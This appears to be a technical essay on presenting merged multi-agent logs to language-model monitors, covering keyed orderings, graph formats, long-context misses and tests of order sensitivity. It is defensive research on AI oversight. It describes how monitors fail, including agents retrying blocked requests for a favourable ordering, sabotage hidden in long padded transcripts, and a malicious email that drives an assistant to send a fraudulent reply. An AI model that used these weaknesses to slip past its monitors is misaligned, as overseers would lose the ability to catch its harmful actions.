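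In the original benchmark, the order of the tools depended on a random number that Python generates when a program starts. Changing that number altered 14.2% of the verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B on average. With the keyed order, changing the number altered no verdicts for any of the seven models. The verdict still depends on the key, but an evaluator can average over several keys. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate was 38.1%, compared with 29.5% and 48.3% for the two alphabetical orders.

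Some events in a log must come before others, so a builder can't simply shuffle them. Instead, at each step, the builder can print the event with the lowest keyed number among those whose predecessors are already in the text. The number should depend on the agent and the event's place in that agent's log as well as on the content, so that identical lines get different numbers.

This method doesn't give every interleaving the same chance. If *x*₁ must come before *x*₂ and *y* can go anywhere, there are three interleavings. The one that starts with *y* has probability 1/2, *x*₁, *x*₂, *y* has 1/3, and *x*₁, *y*, *x*₂ has 1/6. The method is good enough for breaking ties fairly between *x*₁ and *y*, but averaging over keys does not give an equally weighted average over all interleavings.

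If the monitor can block actions, the key has to stay secret. It also has to stay the same when an agent submits the same request again, because with a fresh key each time, the agent could retry until a favourable order came up. Bounite and Iklassov assume that whoever submits a request can rearrange the evidence but not reword it. Agents can reword their requests, and every change of wording draws new numbers, so a builder should also limit how often an agent may retry after a block. (Anthropic's auto mode has such a limit. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, it goes back to asking the user, if there is one.)

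A keyed order removes the bias from ties between independent events, but the order of those events doesn't matter. For a2 and b1, which are dependent, it makes the direction of the error random instead of constant. The monitor would still read about a definite leak or a definite non-leak when the log supports neither. Dependent events of unknown order therefore need a note in the text or a transcript for each order.

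### Long logs

A merged log is longer than each of the logs it combines, and language models overlook more in long texts. If twenty subagents each produce a log of 50,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the merged log is a million tokens long.

In tests, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read transcripts in which an agent maliciously disabled a firewall. The models missed the sabotage 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work came before the transcript. Harmful actions in the middle of a long text were the hardest to find. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the transcript and 100,000 after it, the detection rate of a model without extended reasoning fell to 5%. The rate fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning.

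The testers padded the transcripts with unrelated single-agent sessions joined end to end. This is close to printing one block per agent, except that agents in a real run work on a common task, so their logs may be harder to tell apart. The harmful action took up only a short section of each transcript, so the tests don't show how much harder it is for a monitor to catch the harmful action when a write is moved away from the read that depends on it. Distance probably makes the connection harder to find, but that is an inference from the results on length. Newer models may do better.

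Two countermeasures had some success. Monitoring the run at several points helped, because a harmful action is then near the end of at least one of the texts the monitor reads. Reminding the monitor after each tool call to look for harmful actions helped with obvious attacks but not with subtler ones with 300,000 tokens of padding on both sides.

These results favour the causal past as the layout for judging one action, because it leaves out unrelated work and puts the action at the end. How much text it leaves out depends on when the action takes place. A subagent that has received only its instructions has a short causal past, but a main agent that has just collected the reports of twenty subagents has nearly the whole run in its causal past, so the builder has to cut the text in some other way.

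The builder can leave out parts of each event. When Anthropic added the agent's own explanations and the tool results to what the auto mode classifier reads, the classifier got worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent fewer chances to present its actions in a good light. The test set had only 52 actions that overstepped, all from single sessions. The classifier caught the most dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. If the monitor has to find a leak between agents, dropping tool results also removes the text that settled the order of a2 and b1, so the builder should first work out the edges and keep them in the text as short references.

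### Which layout for which question

| Monitoring question | Layout | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run cause harm? | Pieces of each agent's log in an order that follows the edges, with a note wherever an important order is unknown | The text can become very long |
| What did an agent know when it acted? | Causal past of the action | A missing edge removes events that the agent knew about |
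| Should a pending action go ahead? | Causal past of the action, once the records of all its causes have arrived, plus the current status of anything that could make it unsafe | Delays, and lost records |
| Did one agent stick to its own instructions? | That agent's log alone | Its instructions may themselves go beyond what the user wanted |
| Is the timing of events suspicious? | Timestamp order, with the time on every line | Clocks that disagree |
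| Did someone delay or hold back records? | Arrival order, next to the timestamps | Network delays can look like tampering |
| Do two versions of a monitor differ? | The same layout for both, with keyed ties and several keys | A single key may favour one version |

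## Giving the monitor a graph instead of a flat transcript

Every layout so far puts the events in one sequence, so the monitor reads about C's linter either before or after B's email, even though the run fixed no order between them. A builder can avoid this by giving the monitor the graph itself, which has no edges between C's events and the others and so doesn't place C's work before or after theirs. But a language model reads text, so the builder still has to write the graph out line by line.

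### What goes into the graph

The nodes are usually events, and each edge can be labeled with its type: sequence (a1 to a2), message, data flow (a2 to b1) or delegation (from the main agent to a subagent it started). With these labels, the monitor can follow delegation edges from B's email back to the agent that gave B its task, or data-flow edges back to the customer file.

Some designs use agents as nodes instead. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) draws a node for each agent and each tool, and an edge with a timestamp for each message or tool call. Such a graph has few nodes even if every agent takes thousands of steps. However, all of an agent's steps share one node, so only the timestamps show their order. In the six-event run, the graph would connect both A and B to the notes tool whether or not B read A's summary, so a monitor that has to find the leak needs events as nodes.

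Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, includes agents, their decisions, their tool calls and the resources they use, such as files. Execution edges connect each step to its agent and to the next step. Dependency edges show what a step relied on, and each has a grade:

- *Observed*: the log shows the access, for example because two steps name the same file.
- *Declared*: additional logging recorded reads and writes that the ordinary log leaves out.
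- *Inferred*: the edge rests on an assumption, the weakest being that every step used every earlier step.

A builder can use these grades to note the evidence behind each edge. "Observed" means only that two steps used the same resource; data may not have passed between them. Zhao did not test graphs that mix the grades, so it is unclear whether a monitor would use them well.

A graph can also leave out information the monitor needs. Wang and colleagues describe a reduced graph that keeps the links between claims and their evidence but drops causal and procedural edges. This graph is useful for checking an agent's answer, but two different runs can have the same one, so a monitor can't use it to reconstruct how the agents acted.

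### The same run in three forms

Suppose again that b1 returned A's summary. The flat text is then:

```
A reads customers.csv
A writes notes.md
B reads notes.md
B emails an outside address
C runs the linter
C runs the formatter
```

An event list can give every event an ID and a field for its direct dependencies:

```
a1  A reads customers.csv        depends on: nothing
a2  A writes notes.md            depends on: a1
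b1  B reads notes.md             depends on: a2
b2  B emails an outside address  depends on: b1
c1  C runs the linter            depends on: nothing
c2  C runs the formatter         depends on: c1
```

An edge list separates the events from the links:

```
Nodes
a1  A reads customers.csv
a2  A writes notes.md
b1  B reads notes.md
b2  B emails an outside address
c1  C runs the linter
c2  C runs the formatter

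Edges
a1 -> a2  same agent
a2 -> b1  through notes.md
b1 -> b2  same agent
c1 -> c2  same agent
```

The flat text has 22 words, and each of the other two has 46, not counting arrows. The relative difference is smaller in a real log, where one event can be hundreds of words long and an edge takes only a few. But the builder should list only direct dependencies, because linking every event to everything in its causal past could produce up to 19,900 edges for 200 events.

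With the flat text, the monitor has to infer that B's read returned what A had written, and nothing indicates that C's position at the bottom is meaningless. The "depends on" fields make both facts clear, and the monitor can trace the email back to the customer file by looking up one ID at a time. The edge list also gives the type of each link, but the monitor has to go back and forth between two lists to learn what the linked events were.

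Both graph forms have a gap if the log doesn't show what b1 returned. The edge from a2 to b1 is then missing, so a2 and b1 look just like a1 and c1, whose order doesn't matter. The builder should therefore add a line without a direction:

```
a2 -- b1  both use notes.md, order unknown
```

### A graph still has to be written in some order

The six nodes in the edge list can appear in 6! = 720 orders and the four edges in 4! = 24, so there are 720 × 24 = 17,280 ways to write the same graph, although the run has only 15 possible interleavings. Shuffling these lines is less dangerous than shuffling a transcript, because a line's position in an edge list doesn't indicate when an event happened, but a language model may still give a different answer when the order changes.

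Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, studied this with abstract graphs, not agent logs. They separately varied three features of the text:

- the names of the nodes
- the structure, which could be an edge list, a list of each node's neighbours or a matrix with a row and a column for every node, together with the order of the entries
- the syntax, such as plain text, JSON or Python code

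Six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters answered 49 types of question about 100 graphs each. The models ran at temperature zero, so identical inputs gave identical answers.

Renaming the nodes changed the models' accuracy, sometimes because the original names gave away the answer. In one task, the model had to divide the nodes into two groups, and in the original data the solution always separated the low numbers from the high ones. Models fine-tuned on such data did worse when the nodes had random numbers. Event IDs can create the same problem if a builder numbers the events e1 to e6 by their line in the merged file, because the IDs then put the log's arbitrary order back into the monitor's input.

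Sorted edge lists gave results close to those for the original text, while matrices often gave considerably worse ones. Changing the structure affected the fine-tuned models most, while the results of the two largest models, which had no special training on graphs, stayed fairly steady. A monitor fine-tuned on one graph format may therefore not work with another.

The order of the edges also matters. According to Herbst and colleagues, Ge and colleagues had earlier tested models on five tasks and found that they did better when the edge list followed paths through the graph than when it was in random order. Depth-first order, which follows one path to its end before starting another, was better for questions about the whole graph. Breadth-first order, which lists all of a node's neighbours before moving further away, was better for local questions. One likely reason is that with a shuffled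 list, the model has to search all the edges every time it looks for a node's neighbours.

For a monitor judging B's email, this suggests listing the edges backwards from the email: b1 to b2, then a2 to b1, then a1 to a2. That is an inference from puzzles about abstract graphs, so a builder should test it on real logs. If an event has several direct causes, the builder also needs a rule for which to list first. The keyed order that Bounite and Iklassov propose for evidence would work here.

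### How the log's order gets into the graph

A sensible listing order doesn't help if the edges themselves depend on how somebody merged the log. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, a benchmark for detecting errors in multi-agent runs, build a graph for some of their detectors by adding an edge from one agent to another whenever the second acts directly after the first. Their software runs the agents one at a time, so the sequence is real. For concurrent agents, the same rule produces different graphs from equivalent interleavings. These are the results for the six-event run, without edges from an agent to itself:

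| Interleaving | Edges | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b1, b2, c1, c2 | A→B, B→C | Yes |
| a1, a2, c1, c2, b1, b2 | A→C, C→B | Yes |
| a1, c1, a2, b1, c2, b2 | A→B, A→C, B→C, C→A, C→B | Yes |
| a1, b1, a2, b2, c1, c2 | A→B, B→A, B→C | No |

The edge from A to B is missing from one run with a leak and present in the run without a leak. A monitor that took A→B to mean that A's data reached B would be wrong about both runs.

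Edges that look like real dependencies can have the same fault. For coding and web runs, Zhao connects each access to a file or page to the previous access to the same file or page. This works for one agent that takes one step at a time. In a merged log without the text of b1, the rule would connect a2 to b1 only if A's write happened to appear above B's read in the log, and the edge would still get the grade "observed".

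In an extreme case, the graph gives a monitor no more information than line numbers would. Zhao also examined Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs whose logs don't record what each step read or wrote, so the only available assumption was that every step depended on all earlier ones. In a run of *n* steps, the step with *i* steps before it has *i* incoming edges and *n* − 1 − *i* outgoing ones, so every step's edges can be calculated from its position.

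Edges taken from message IDs, call IDs and version numbers don't change when somebody reorders the file. All 15 leaking interleavings give the same four edges. A builder can check this without running a monitor by shuffling the merged log into another permitted interleaving, rebuilding the graph and comparing the two graphs. Any edge that appears or disappears came from the order of the lines.

### Language models that read graphs

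The study that comes closest to isolating the effect of a graph on a language model is by Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They used Who&When, which according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) has 126 logs from automatically generated systems and 58 from a hand-built one. The model's task was to find the step at which a run first went wrong. For Claude Opus 5, the results on 125 of the automatically generated runs were:

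| What the model received | Runs with the correct step |
|---|---|
| Raw log | 58 (46.4%) |
| Log with each agent's consecutive steps grouped | 61 (48.8%) |
| Influence graph and raw log | 65 (52.0%) |
| Adaptive influence graph and raw log in one prompt | 63 (50.4%) |
| Adaptive influence graph to explore, with log entries opened on request | 69 (55.2%) |

Only the grouped log isolates the effect of the format, since it contains the same steps word for word. It helped Opus 5 find the step in three more runs, but the model named the right agent less often (63.2% instead of 67.2%). The same grouping helped two weaker models far more, raising Claude Sonnet 4 from 20.6% to 48.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 19.8% to 45.2%. So the format can make a large difference, but perhaps not for the strongest models.

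The influence graphs add content as well as structure. A language model first reads the log, summarizes what each group of steps received and produced, and draws an edge where a later group inherited part of an error. In the adaptive version, it also decides how to group the steps. The improvement from 61 to 65 runs may come from the summaries or the extra analysis rather than from the graph structure. The best result also depends on letting the model explore, because the adaptive graph did worse than the simpler one when each was given in a single prompt.

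Turning a log into a graph doesn't always improve results. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* rebuilds a log as a hierarchy of causes. When Bakish and colleagues ran this method with Opus 5, it found the correct step in 45.2% of runs, slightly below the result for the raw log.

These experiments concern mistakes in logs with a given order, and none reordered concurrent events. The grouped format would be vulnerable to such reordering. The interleaving a1, c1, a2, b1, c2, b2 has six groups because no agent acts twice in a row, while an equivalent log with one block per agent has three.

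SentinelAgent uses a graph for security monitoring. Before a run, a language model generates a list of paths an attacker could take through the system, and human experts revise it. During the run, SentinelAgent uses other models to check individual agents, tools and messages, and compares the run's path with the list. If the run matches a listed path, SentinelAgent checks everything on that path again with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to a human.

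SentinelAgent tested this on an assistant that sorts and answers email. In one attack, a malicious email caused the assistant to send a fraudulent reply. The message passed from the email listener to the classifier, the responder and the email sender. A normal automatic reply takes the same path, so SentinelAgent also needed the content of the messages and the recipient's address to detect the attack.

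He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent caught this attack, another on the same assistant, and a third on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system. They give no detection or false-alarm rates for these case studies, and they did not run the same checks on a flat log. The cases therefore show that such a monitor can work, but not that it works better with a graph than with a flat log.

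### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes the graph as numbers instead of text. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it. In a simple version, every round updates node *v* by

new value of *v* = φ(old value of *v*, sum of the old values of *v*'s neighbours)

where φ is a function that the network learns. After a few rounds, the network adds up or averages the values of all the nodes and calculates a score. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the listing order can't affect the result. In matrix form, let *A* have a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if an edge runs from node *i* to node *j*, and let *P* be a matrix that reorders the nodes. Then the network *f* satisfies

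*f*(*PAP*ᵀ) = *f*(*A*)

as long as the nodes keep their own descriptions when they change places.

This guarantee covers only the order in which a given graph is listed. If the graph's edges or node descriptions depend on the order of the log, the score can still change with that order. Zhao's networks, for example, receive each step's relative position in the log, so swapping a1 and c1 could change their output even though the two events are independent.

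The networks also lose most of the text. Zhao describes each step with eight numbers covering its type, whether it read or wrote something, and its position, so an email with customer data and an email about lunch would look the same. Ma and colleagues keep more by converting the agents' instructions and outputs into embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly represent a text's meaning. An embedding may show that B's email is about customers, but it probably won't show whether the email includes a particular account number. The most common type of graph network also has trouble with some simple questions about structure, such as how many cycles a graph contains.

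In MAADBench, agents solve puzzles in a simulated escape room, and a program checks each action against a known answer. Ma and colleagues tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of them wrong. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong action a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Input | Training | AUC |
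|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, a language model | Whole run as text | None | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Whole run as text | Six examples in the prompt | 0.63 |
| TAM | Graph | Correct actions only | 0.42 |
| DOMINANT | Graph | Correct actions only | 0.70 |
| G-Safeguard | Graph | 5% of the wrong actions labelled | 0.80 |
| G-Safeguard | Graph | All actions labelled | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | Token counts, timings and embeddings | All actions labelled | 0.88 |

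The input, the training and the type of model all change between rows of this table, and the best detector doesn't use a graph, so we can't conclude from it that graphs beat text. Gemma 4 31B is also much smaller than the models a company would probably use as monitors.

The overall scores can also mislead. DOMINANT scored 0.70 across all actions, but when Ma and colleagues compared only actions of the same type, it averaged 0.45. Gemma 4 31B, given no examples, averaged 0.64 on that measure. Some types of action went wrong over 40% of the time and others less than 1%, so DOMINANT probably got its higher overall score by recognizing the risky types, without being able to tell which actions within a type were wrong.

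GRADE compares graph networks with a much simpler use of the graph. Zhao calculated four features of each run's dependencies: the number of edges per step, the length of the longest chain, the largest share of the run that depended on any one step, and the largest share that any one step depended on. A simple statistical model used these features, along with counts of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents, to predict whether the run failed its task. The data came from six collections of tool-use, coding and web runs.

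When the training and test runs came from the same collection, three graph networks did about as well as the simple model, with average AUCs of 0.70 to 0.71 against its 0.72. They did worse only when Zhao trained on five collections and tested on the sixth. The simple model then averaged 0.64 and never fell below 0.55, while all three networks had lower averages and one dropped to 0.23 on the web runs. An AUC that low means the network usually rated a successful run as more likely to have failed than a run that did fail. These results show that ignoring node order doesn't prevent a network from learning the wrong pattern. They don't show that ignoring it is harmful, because Zhao used the networks without tuning them and they differed from the simple model in both design and input.

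In another experiment, Zhao randomly changed which earlier steps each step depended on, while keeping the steps, the statistical model and the number of dependencies per step the same. Averaged over the six collections, the AUC was 0.0003 lower with the real edges than with the random ones. On tau-bench, a collection of database tasks, adding the real edges to the counts raised the AUC from 0.619 to 0.665, while adding the random ones raised it to 0.654. Most of the improvement on tau-bench therefore came from how many dependencies each step had. Two of the four features can't change under this rewiring, which limits what the test could detect.

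In a leak, it matters whether a2 leads to b1 or to c1, and four summary numbers are too coarse to show the difference. The experiment is still worth repeating on any monitor that receives a graph, because a language model that gives the same verdicts after someone redirects the edges isn't using the edges.

### When to use a graph, text or both

A graph alone is enough if a program can check the rule. The policy checker FORGE does this by following chains of dependencies. A graph network could also screen large numbers of runs with little compute. In MAADBench, the detectors that weren't language models each finished within 26 minutes, while Gemma 4 31B took 6.2 hours on a more powerful processor. The builder needs labelled examples to train the network, and GRADE's results suggest testing it again whenever the agents start on a new kind of task.

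Text alone is a reasonable choice for a single agent that takes one step at a time, especially when the monitor is a strong model. Most edges in such an agent's graph would just repeat the order of its steps.

For concurrent agents, the monitor should usually get both the graph and the text, because the edges show what reached an agent and only the text shows what that agent sent. In a short run, a list of events with "depends on" fields, with each event placed after the ones it depends on, provides both with little overhead.

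In a long run, the monitor can start with a compact graph and open full log entries as needed. Bakish and colleagues tell their model to follow an edge back to an earlier error only if the log confirms it. A security monitor needs the same instruction, because a tidy graph makes a false edge easy to believe. The monitor must also be able to search the log outside the graph, or it will miss whatever the builder failed to connect.

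Human reviewers also seem to benefit from having both. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 14 researchers review two long runs by AI research agents. The researchers had the full transcript for both runs, and for one they also had a tree of the agent's decisions and several linked views of its results. They reported that these additions made the agent's decisions easier to understand and the review less work. These are the reviewers' own impressions, so they don't show whether the reviewers would have caught more mistakes.

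## Measuring how far a verdict depends on order

A single verdict doesn't show whether the order of the lines influenced it, whether the monitor reads a flat transcript, a graph or both. A builder can test this by showing the monitor the same run in several equivalent orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) defines a metamorphic relation as a rule that if several inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must be related in a certain way too. Here the inputs are equivalent interleavings, and the verdicts should match. If the logs are labelled, the builder also learns which verdicts were wrong.

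### Running the test

1. Collect finished logs with known correct verdicts.
2. Add an edge to each log's graph for every dependent pair, in the direction that the log proves. Only independent events can then change places.
3. Draw ten interleavings that respect all the edges.
4. Ask the monitor about each of them in a new conversation, with the same prompt.
5. Pick one interleaving and show it to the monitor ten times without any change.
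6. Compare how much the verdicts vary across the ten orders with how much they vary across the ten repeats.

If the log does not determine an important order, the interleavings can come from all the equivalence classes, because the monitor should report the same uncertainty for each one.

The presentations should differ only in order. Event numbers must not reveal the old order, and references such as "the version from line 2" must be updated when that line moves. Timestamps in a shuffled log will be out of sequence, which a monitor could reasonably take as a sign of tampering. The simplest solution is to remove the timestamps from all the presentations and test their effect separately.

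All the calls should also go to the same model on the same server software. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested language models that check the work of a customer-support agent. When he repeated one test two months later with a newer version of the server software, the judge gave the same decision on only 289 of 400 runs. Bounite and Iklassov found that two copies of a server with identical settings disagreed on 116 of 397 verdicts. A builder who ran the repeats and the reordered logs months apart might mistake such a difference for an effect of order.

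Even a real change of verdict can result from an error in the test rather than in the monitor. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, checked 937 of the violations by hand, and found that about 60% were true faults. Most of the false alarms arose because it is hard to rewrite natural language without changing the right answer. Reordering a log doesn't change its wording, but if the builder has missed a dependency, the new order describes a different run and a new verdict may be correct, so it is worth checking a sample of the changed verdicts against the dependency list before blaming the monitor.

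### Influence and floor

Let *y*(*c*, *n*) be the monitor's verdict on log *c* when it reads the log in order *n*. Applied to order, Bounite and Iklassov's requirement of decision noninterference is that *y*(*c*, *n*) and *y*(*c*, *n*′) have the same probability distribution for every log *c* and all equivalent orders *n* and *n*′. A monitor that always gives the same answer to the same text violates this requirement if it gives even one log different verdicts in two equivalent orders.

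To measure how far a monitor is from meeting it, they define the *influence* of a change from *n* to *n*′ as the share of logs whose verdict differs:

*I*(*n*, *n*′) = (number of logs with *y*(*c*, *n*) ≠ *y*(*c*, *n*′)) / (number of logs)

The measurement includes only logs on which the monitor reached a verdict every time. Calls that ended in an error or an unreadable answer need a separate total, since a monitor that crashes on half of the orders would otherwise look stable. The *floor* is the influence between two identical presentations, so it measures how often the verdict changes even though the presentation is the same. Subtracting the floor from the influence gives the order sensitivity.

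An invented example shows how the measures differ. A monitor reads each of four logs in four different orders, then reads each log four times in a single order. F means the monitor flagged the log, and C means it cleared the log.

| Log | Correct verdict | Four orders | One order, four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | F F F F | F F F F |
| 2 | Flag | F C F C | F F F F |
| 3 | Clear | C C C C | C C C C |
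| 4 | Clear | C C F C | C C C F |

Four orders make six pairs. The verdicts on log 2 differ in four of the six pairs and those on log 4 in three, so the average influence is (0 + 4/6 + 0 + 3/6) / 4, or about 29%. Among the repeats, only the verdicts on log 4 differ, again in three of six pairs, so the floor is 12.5%. The order sensitivity is the average influence minus the floor, about 17 percentage points.

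The share of logs with split verdicts is easier to explain. It is 50% across orders and 25% across repeats. But it grows with the number of presentations, because each one is another chance for the verdicts to differ, so the builder should use as many repeats as orders. Influence doesn't grow this way, because it always compares two presentations at a time.

The direction of the changes also matters. On log 2, the monitor misses a leak under two of the orders, and an attacker might exploit this. On log 4, it raises a false alarm under one order, but it also does so on one of the repeats, so the order may not be the cause.

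Accuracy under the worst order counts a log as correct only if the monitor was right in every order. The monitor gave the right verdict in 13 of the 16 reordered presentations (81%), but it was right in every order on only two of the four logs (50%). The repeats are again the baseline, because taking the worst of four answers lowers the score even for a monitor that ignores order. In this example, the repeats alone lower it to 75%.

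A monitor violates the requirement when the influence is clearly above the floor, but it may still be sensitive to order when the influence isn't. Bounite and Iklassov give an example in which the probability of success is 0.5 in one state and 0.6 in another. If a monitor flags a log with these probabilities in two orders, its verdicts will differ half the time between the orders, and just as often between repeats of the first order. The builder has to compare how often the monitor flags each order to see the difference. For a single log, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 400 calls per order. If the monitor returns a suspicion score, comparing average scores usually takes fewer calls than comparing flags.

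Comparing verdicts log by log is better than comparing total detection rates, which can stay the same even when individual verdicts change. In one of Bounite and Iklassov's tests of agents under attack, two runs with Gemma-3-27B used different random numbers to set the order of the tools. The outcome changed in 7.0% of cases, but the attack succeeded in 8.2% of cases in both runs because the changes cancelled out.

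Influence also limits what a builder can conclude when comparing two monitors. Each changed verdict changes a monitor's number of correct verdicts by at most one, so a change of order can shift the difference in accuracy between two monitors by at most the sum of their influences. Suppose monitor A is 6 percentage points more accurate than monitor B in one order, and another order changes 5% of A's verdicts and 4% of B's. The difference could shift by as much as 9 points, which would put B 3 points ahead. Testing both monitors on the same set of orders and averaging the results makes the comparison less dependent on any one order.

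### Drawing interleavings without bias

In the six-event run with a known leak, the builder can list all 15 equivalent interleavings. Longer logs have too many to list, so the builder needs a random sample, and the obvious way to draw one is biased.

That method builds the interleaving from the top and, at each step, chooses with equal probability among the events whose predecessors are already in the text. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) calls this rule "random walk" and describes it as the most naive of its scheduling strategies. In the six-event run, a1, a2, b1 and b2 form one chain and c1 and c2 another. The first event is either a1 or c1, so c1 comes first with probability 1/2. If it does, the next event is either a1 or c2, so c2 comes second with probability 1/2. Both of C's events therefore come first in 1/4 of the draws, although only one of the 15 interleavings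 begins that way.

The bias gets worse when the logs differ in length. If one agent has 5,000 events and another has 5, the last of the short log's events appears on average at about line 10 under the naive rule, but at about line 4,170 in a uniform sample. A builder who used the naive rule would hardly ever test whether the monitor notices the short log's events when they come late in the text.

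To draw an interleaving uniformly at random, a sampler must choose each next event with probability proportional to the number of complete interleavings that continue from that choice. *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* contrasts this method with the classical random walk, which needs to know only the choices available at each step but does not generally make all complete runs equally likely.

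Sometimes the counting is easy. *A Quantitative Study of Pure Parallel Processes* (2014) proves a simple rule for runs shaped like a tree, in which each event waits for at most one direct predecessor. The probability of choosing an event is the number of events in its branch, itself included, divided by the number of all remaining events. In the six-event run, C's branch holds two of the six events at the start and one of the remaining five after c1. The probability that C's events both come first is therefore

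2/6 × 1/5 = 1/15

as it should be. For agents that never interact, this means choosing the next agent in proportion to how many events it has left. A main agent that starts subagents still fits the tree, but when it waits for several of their reports, the event that receives the last report has more than one predecessor, and the rule no longer applies.

For arbitrary graphs, Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that counting the interleavings is #P-complete. However, a builder can draw a sample without counting by using a Markov chain, a process in which each random step depends only on the current state:

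1. Start with any interleaving that respects the edges.
2. With probability 1/2, leave it as it is.
3. Otherwise, pick one of the *n* − 1 pairs of neighbouring events at random. Swap them if no edge requires their current order.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then take the result as the sample.

If one swap turns interleaving *x* into *y*, the same swap turns *y* back into *x*, and both steps have probability 1/(2(*n* − 1)). Moves in the two directions therefore balance when all interleavings are equally likely. A series of permitted swaps can turn any interleaving into any other, and the chance of staying in place prevents the chain from alternating between two groups of interleavings. Because of these properties, the chain's distribution approaches uniform wherever it starts.

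It is hard to know how many steps are enough. An event that moves one line up or down at random needs on the order of *n*² moves to cross a log of *n* lines, and each step has about a 1/*n* chance of moving it. The number of steps needed therefore grows roughly as *n*³, which is about 10¹¹ for 5,000 lines. A builder can reduce *n* by moving pieces of each agent's log as units, but the sample then covers only the interleavings that keep those pieces together. On a small graph like the six-event run, the builder can check the code by counting how often C's events both come first. On a large graph, samples from two very different starting points should at least look alike.

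Another option is coupling from the past, which uses shared random choices to make the result independent of the starting point. *The Combinatorics of Barrier Synchronization* (2019) mentions such a procedure for linear extensions but notes that the original description gives relatively few details. It also mentions earlier work on random testing that recommends uniform samples because it is otherwise difficult to generate executions without bias.

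A uniform sample measures the monitor's sensitivity across all the equivalent orders, but the orders in which real logs arrive are far from uniform. A fast agent's lines come early, and a machine that sends records in batches produces blocks of its own lines. The builder should also test the orders that the merging code produces in practice, because they determine how often the problem will occur in use.

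### Seven judges and reordered evidence

The best measurement so far is Bounite and Iklassov's experiment with judges that approve or refuse an agent's actions. They took 98 proposed tool calls from conversations in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, without selecting them by outcome. For each one, the judge received a packet in JSON (a standard data format) with the policy, the conversation and the proposed call. The judge could allow the call, block it or ask the user.

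Each judge received every packet in a standard order and in ten random orders, except for K2-Horizon-375B, which received eight random orders, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received six. The content was byte-for-byte the same in every order. Each judge also received the standard version again, unchanged.

| Judge | Orders shown | Proposals with split decisions | Number split only between allow and block | Disagreement between two random orders |
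|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 7% | 7 | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 17% | 17 | 7% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 9 | 26% | 25 | 8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11 | 65% | 5 | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 89% | 70 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 90% | 11 | 39% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 | 91% | 10 | 39% |

Random variation explains little of this. Two identical presentations led to different decisions in at most 2.8% of the pairs. The gap between the effect of reordering and random variation is smallest for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave different decisions on 1 of the 98 proposals when shown the same packet twice. Its lead over the other judges is also a little smaller than the table suggests because it was tested on fewer orders. On the same seven orders, the other judges gave split decisions on 13% to 85% of the proposals.

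Whenever one of the three most stable judges changed its verdict, it allowed the action under one order and blocked it under another. Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B mostly switched between allowing an action and asking the user, which is less dangerous. Of the proposals they didn't allow in the standard order, six of the judges allowed 71% to 86% in at least one random order. For the stronger of these judges, that percentage is based on very few cases. Qwen3.8-27B held back only five proposals in the standard order and allowed four of them in at least one random order.

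These proposals have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show how accuracy changes under the worst order. Bounite and Iklassov rearranged the parts of a packet, for example by putting the policy after the conversation instead of before it. They kept the turns of the conversation in sequence and didn't interleave events from several agents, so the task differs from a monitor's. Reordering events could have a smaller effect, particularly if the text states the dependencies, or a larger one, because a monitor may read line order as the order in time. The percentages therefore don't carry over to merged logs. The results do show that a judge can answer identical requests consistently and still change its verdict when the order changes, so repeating one presentation doesn't test whether the verdict depends on order.

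### Orders that a random sample misses

A random sample of orders can make a monitor look better than it is, because the most harmful orders may be rare. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) constructed such orders in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*. They gave fifteen language models 2,000 items of two kinds, such as positive and negative texts, with 1,100 of one kind and 900 of the other, and asked which kind was more common. The items were easy, since two models had to label each one correctly on its own before it went into the test. According to the study, a model that labelled only 90% of the items correctly would name the wrong majority only about once in a billion attempts if its errors were independent.

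The same items were arranged in seven patterns, one of them random. Every model's accuracy was at least 40 percentage points higher on its best pattern than on its worst. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had one of the best overall accuracies (81.7%), and 90 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The models generally did best when all the majority items came first, and over half of those compared did worst when these items were in the middle. The gaps are rough estimates because each of the six non-random patterns had only ten runs for each of three selections of items. Two of the models also ran out of room for their answers in about nine runs out of ten, so their results are not very informative.

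The models probably read later items less carefully. Chen and colleagues examined 222 written reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly mentioned items in sequence from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. Prompts that stressed checking every item, or suggested counting in groups, didn't consistently help. The effect of order was still visible with 100 items.

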